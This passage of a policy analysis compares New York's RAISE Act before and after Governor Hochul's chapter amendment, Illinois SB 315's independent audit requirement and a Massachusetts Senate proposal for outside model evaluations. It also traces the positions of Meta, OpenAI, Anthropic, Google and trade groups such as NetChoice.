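The alliance also predicted that developers would respond by barring New York companies from using their open models. Meta had done something similar in Europe with its multimodal Llama models. But such a licence would have given developers weak protection, because the act covered any frontier model operating even partly in New York. If someone in Manhattan had ignored the licence and run the model, the act could have applied to it.

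As in California, startups had an indirect stake because they used models that larger companies might stop publishing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was also worried about smaller companies and thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear. He had no open-weight business to protect, which suggests that the drafting caused some of the concern.

The letter's last objection was the familiar one that training compute is a bad measure of risk, which the distillation rule only partly addressed.

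The act left other laws in place and expressly allowed a developer to argue that another person was responsible. It did not remove existing legal protections against harm by third parties, although the National Law Review also claims that it would.

### What Hochul changed

In New York, the governor and legislature can agree on changes to a bill after it passes, and the legislature then enacts them in a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that such an amendment would follow. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* gives the signing date as 19 December 2025. More than 150 parents had asked her to sign the act unchanged.

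The chapter amendment, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the act's main provisions with new ones, many of them copied from SB 53.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Companies that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing | No special rule |
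| Scale of disaster | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" safeguards before release | The company follows its own published framework |
| Release ban | Yes, if the risk was unreasonable | None |
| Harm through another person | Counted only under three conditions | No such test |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger |
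| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amendment kept the deadline for reporting incidents at 72 hours, although Field reported that Hochul had lengthened it. The amendment did shorten the list of reportable incidents. Malicious use of a model's weights is no longer reportable in itself, and unauthorised access to them is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury.

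Removing the release ban addressed the AI Alliance's most serious objection. A developer can now publish a frontier model's weights in New York if it follows its own framework and describes the risk honestly. The clause on other people's acts became less necessary because the state no longer has to decide whether a release was unreasonably dangerous. Developers can still argue that someone else caused a disaster.

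The alliance had also complained about the compute threshold and the paperwork. The threshold stayed, and the paperwork grew in some respects. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of a new state office that will administer the act. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the office can also add transparency requirements by regulation. Meta could therefore face stricter disclosure rules in New York without another vote in the legislature.

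The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 define catastrophic risk identically. New York also copied California's definition of a frontier developer, including its gap for a model that two companies train one after the other.

Hochul did not publicly explain the rewrite. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably considered the California model less likely to provoke an industry backlash, and they report that many people saw the change as a concession to technology companies. Meta had already called California's SB 53 "a positive step", so the rewrite was consistent with its stated view. But OpenAI, Google and the venture capital groups also had an interest in the change, and there is no public record of what Meta requested.

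### Illinois and the return of an older objection

Illinois followed the same basic model but added outside audits. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, according to the newspaper company CNHI, which named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers the bill covers. The House passed it six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

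The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough or a model is safe. For example, if Meta promised to test whether each new model could help people make biological weapons, the auditor would look for evidence that Meta ran the tests, without repeating them or judging whether the results justified a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to an NBC News report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Failing to reply by a reporter's deadline is very weak evidence of a company's position, and no statement by Meta on the bill is known.

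Meta's trade associations NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress were more outspoken than the company and opposed the bill. Bos (2026) gave NetChoice's reasons in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, her testimony to an Illinois House committee on 26 May. She argued that frontier AI auditing did not exist as a profession, that nobody licensed or certified such auditors, and that the bill's "generally accepted auditing standards" had yet to be written. By that argument, a company could face a penalty of up to $3 million for failing to obtain an audit that nobody was qualified to perform.

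This is very close to Sherman's 2024 complaint about missing standards. Bos did not raise his other argument, about copies that strangers modify. She also asked for a study of whether competent auditors and standards could realistically exist, with audits to begin only afterwards. Sherman is not known to have proposed this. NetChoice noted that its views were not necessarily those of its members, so even the similar argument cannot be attributed to Meta.

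*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the argument weak because companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit itself is modest. That is mostly persuasive, since an auditor doesn't need an agreed benchmark for biological risk to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But the Center also identifies a problem that more time will not solve. Some companies commit only that they "may" do things such as consult outside experts, and no auditor can show that a company broke a promise like that. The audit could therefore reward a developer for writing a vague framework.

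The version of New York's bill that passed both houses in June 2025 contains no audit requirement, although the Center also writes that the state first passed one and then removed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says only that advocates had pushed for audits, which did not survive in either of the earlier laws.

Bos also objected to a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and asked whether a 0.1 percent chance would be acceptable. The signed Illinois law probably has no such ban, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized" and neither California nor New York has one. The argument about modified models had little basis in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly defined a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, with enough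 computing power to meet the bill's threshold. A person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy with little computing power probably does not qualify, and an audit of Meta would cover Meta's own promises.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, including disasters involving biological weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill would have gone further than Sherman, who had objected to "disproportionate" obligations rather than to all liability.

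### Massachusetts and independent evaluation

The Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois in July 2026, when it added frontier AI rules to a large economic development bill. The 23 July amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require an annual audit like the one in Illinois and a separate evaluation of the models themselves.

Each large developer would have to publish a report on the catastrophic risks of its models and update it at least every 180 days. It would then have 30 days to engage an outside evaluator, and would need an evaluation at least every 120 days regardless. Unless a company updated its report more often than required, some evaluators would review a report that had already been evaluated.

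The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the company's models could automate AI research, and would say where they disagreed with the company's report. They would have access to unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, and would publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them to the company. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

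The amendment is meant to protect the evaluators' independence. The developer could pay them at market rates, but they could not depend on it financially, and it could not make payment conditional on the result. The Attorney General would set standards for evaluators within a year and could publicly rate the evaluators. This partly answers NetChoice's complaint in Illinois, because the state would help create the profession the law requires. But the evaluations could begin before the standards were ready.

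For Meta, the proposal could reopen the question of modified models, because evaluators would have to take a developer's safeguards into account. With a closed model such as Muse Wonder, they could examine the filters and monitoring on Meta's servers. With an open-weight model above the compute threshold, they would have to consider how much protection the safeguards gave once anyone could remove them. The amendment does not mention copies modified by others or make Meta responsible for them. At most, it could lead to a public report in which an outsider disagreed with Meta's judgement that a model was safe to publish.

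Companies that had agreed on the Illinois law split over the Massachusetts proposal. Ryan reports that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law instead. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. He also said those evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

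Delay is a real drawback if a company waits for each evaluation before releasing a model, but the amendment only sets a schedule for evaluations and does not require the company to wait. OpenAI's argument about inconsistency between states was stronger, but it had less reason to make that argument in Illinois, where the bill largely followed the laws in California and New York.

Google also opposed the Massachusetts text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, a summary of reporting by The Information. The safety groups Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it. Meta has no known public position on it. None of OpenAI's reported objections concerned open weights or modified copies, which is unsurprising because its strongest models are closed.

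| | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit of compliance | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, from 2027 at the earliest |
| Independent evaluation of the models' risks | No | At least every 120 days |
| Anthropic | For | For |
| OpenAI | For | Against; prefers the Illinois approach |
| Google | No position known | Against |
| Meta | No position known | No position known |
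| Status in early December 2026 | Law | In negotiation between the two chambers |

The proposal may not become law. The Massachusetts House had passed its own economic development bill without any frontier AI rules, by 148 to 2 on 8 July, and Governor Maura Healey's original plan had none either. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions. The talks were still stuck on 3 December, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers approve a common text by 5 January 2027.
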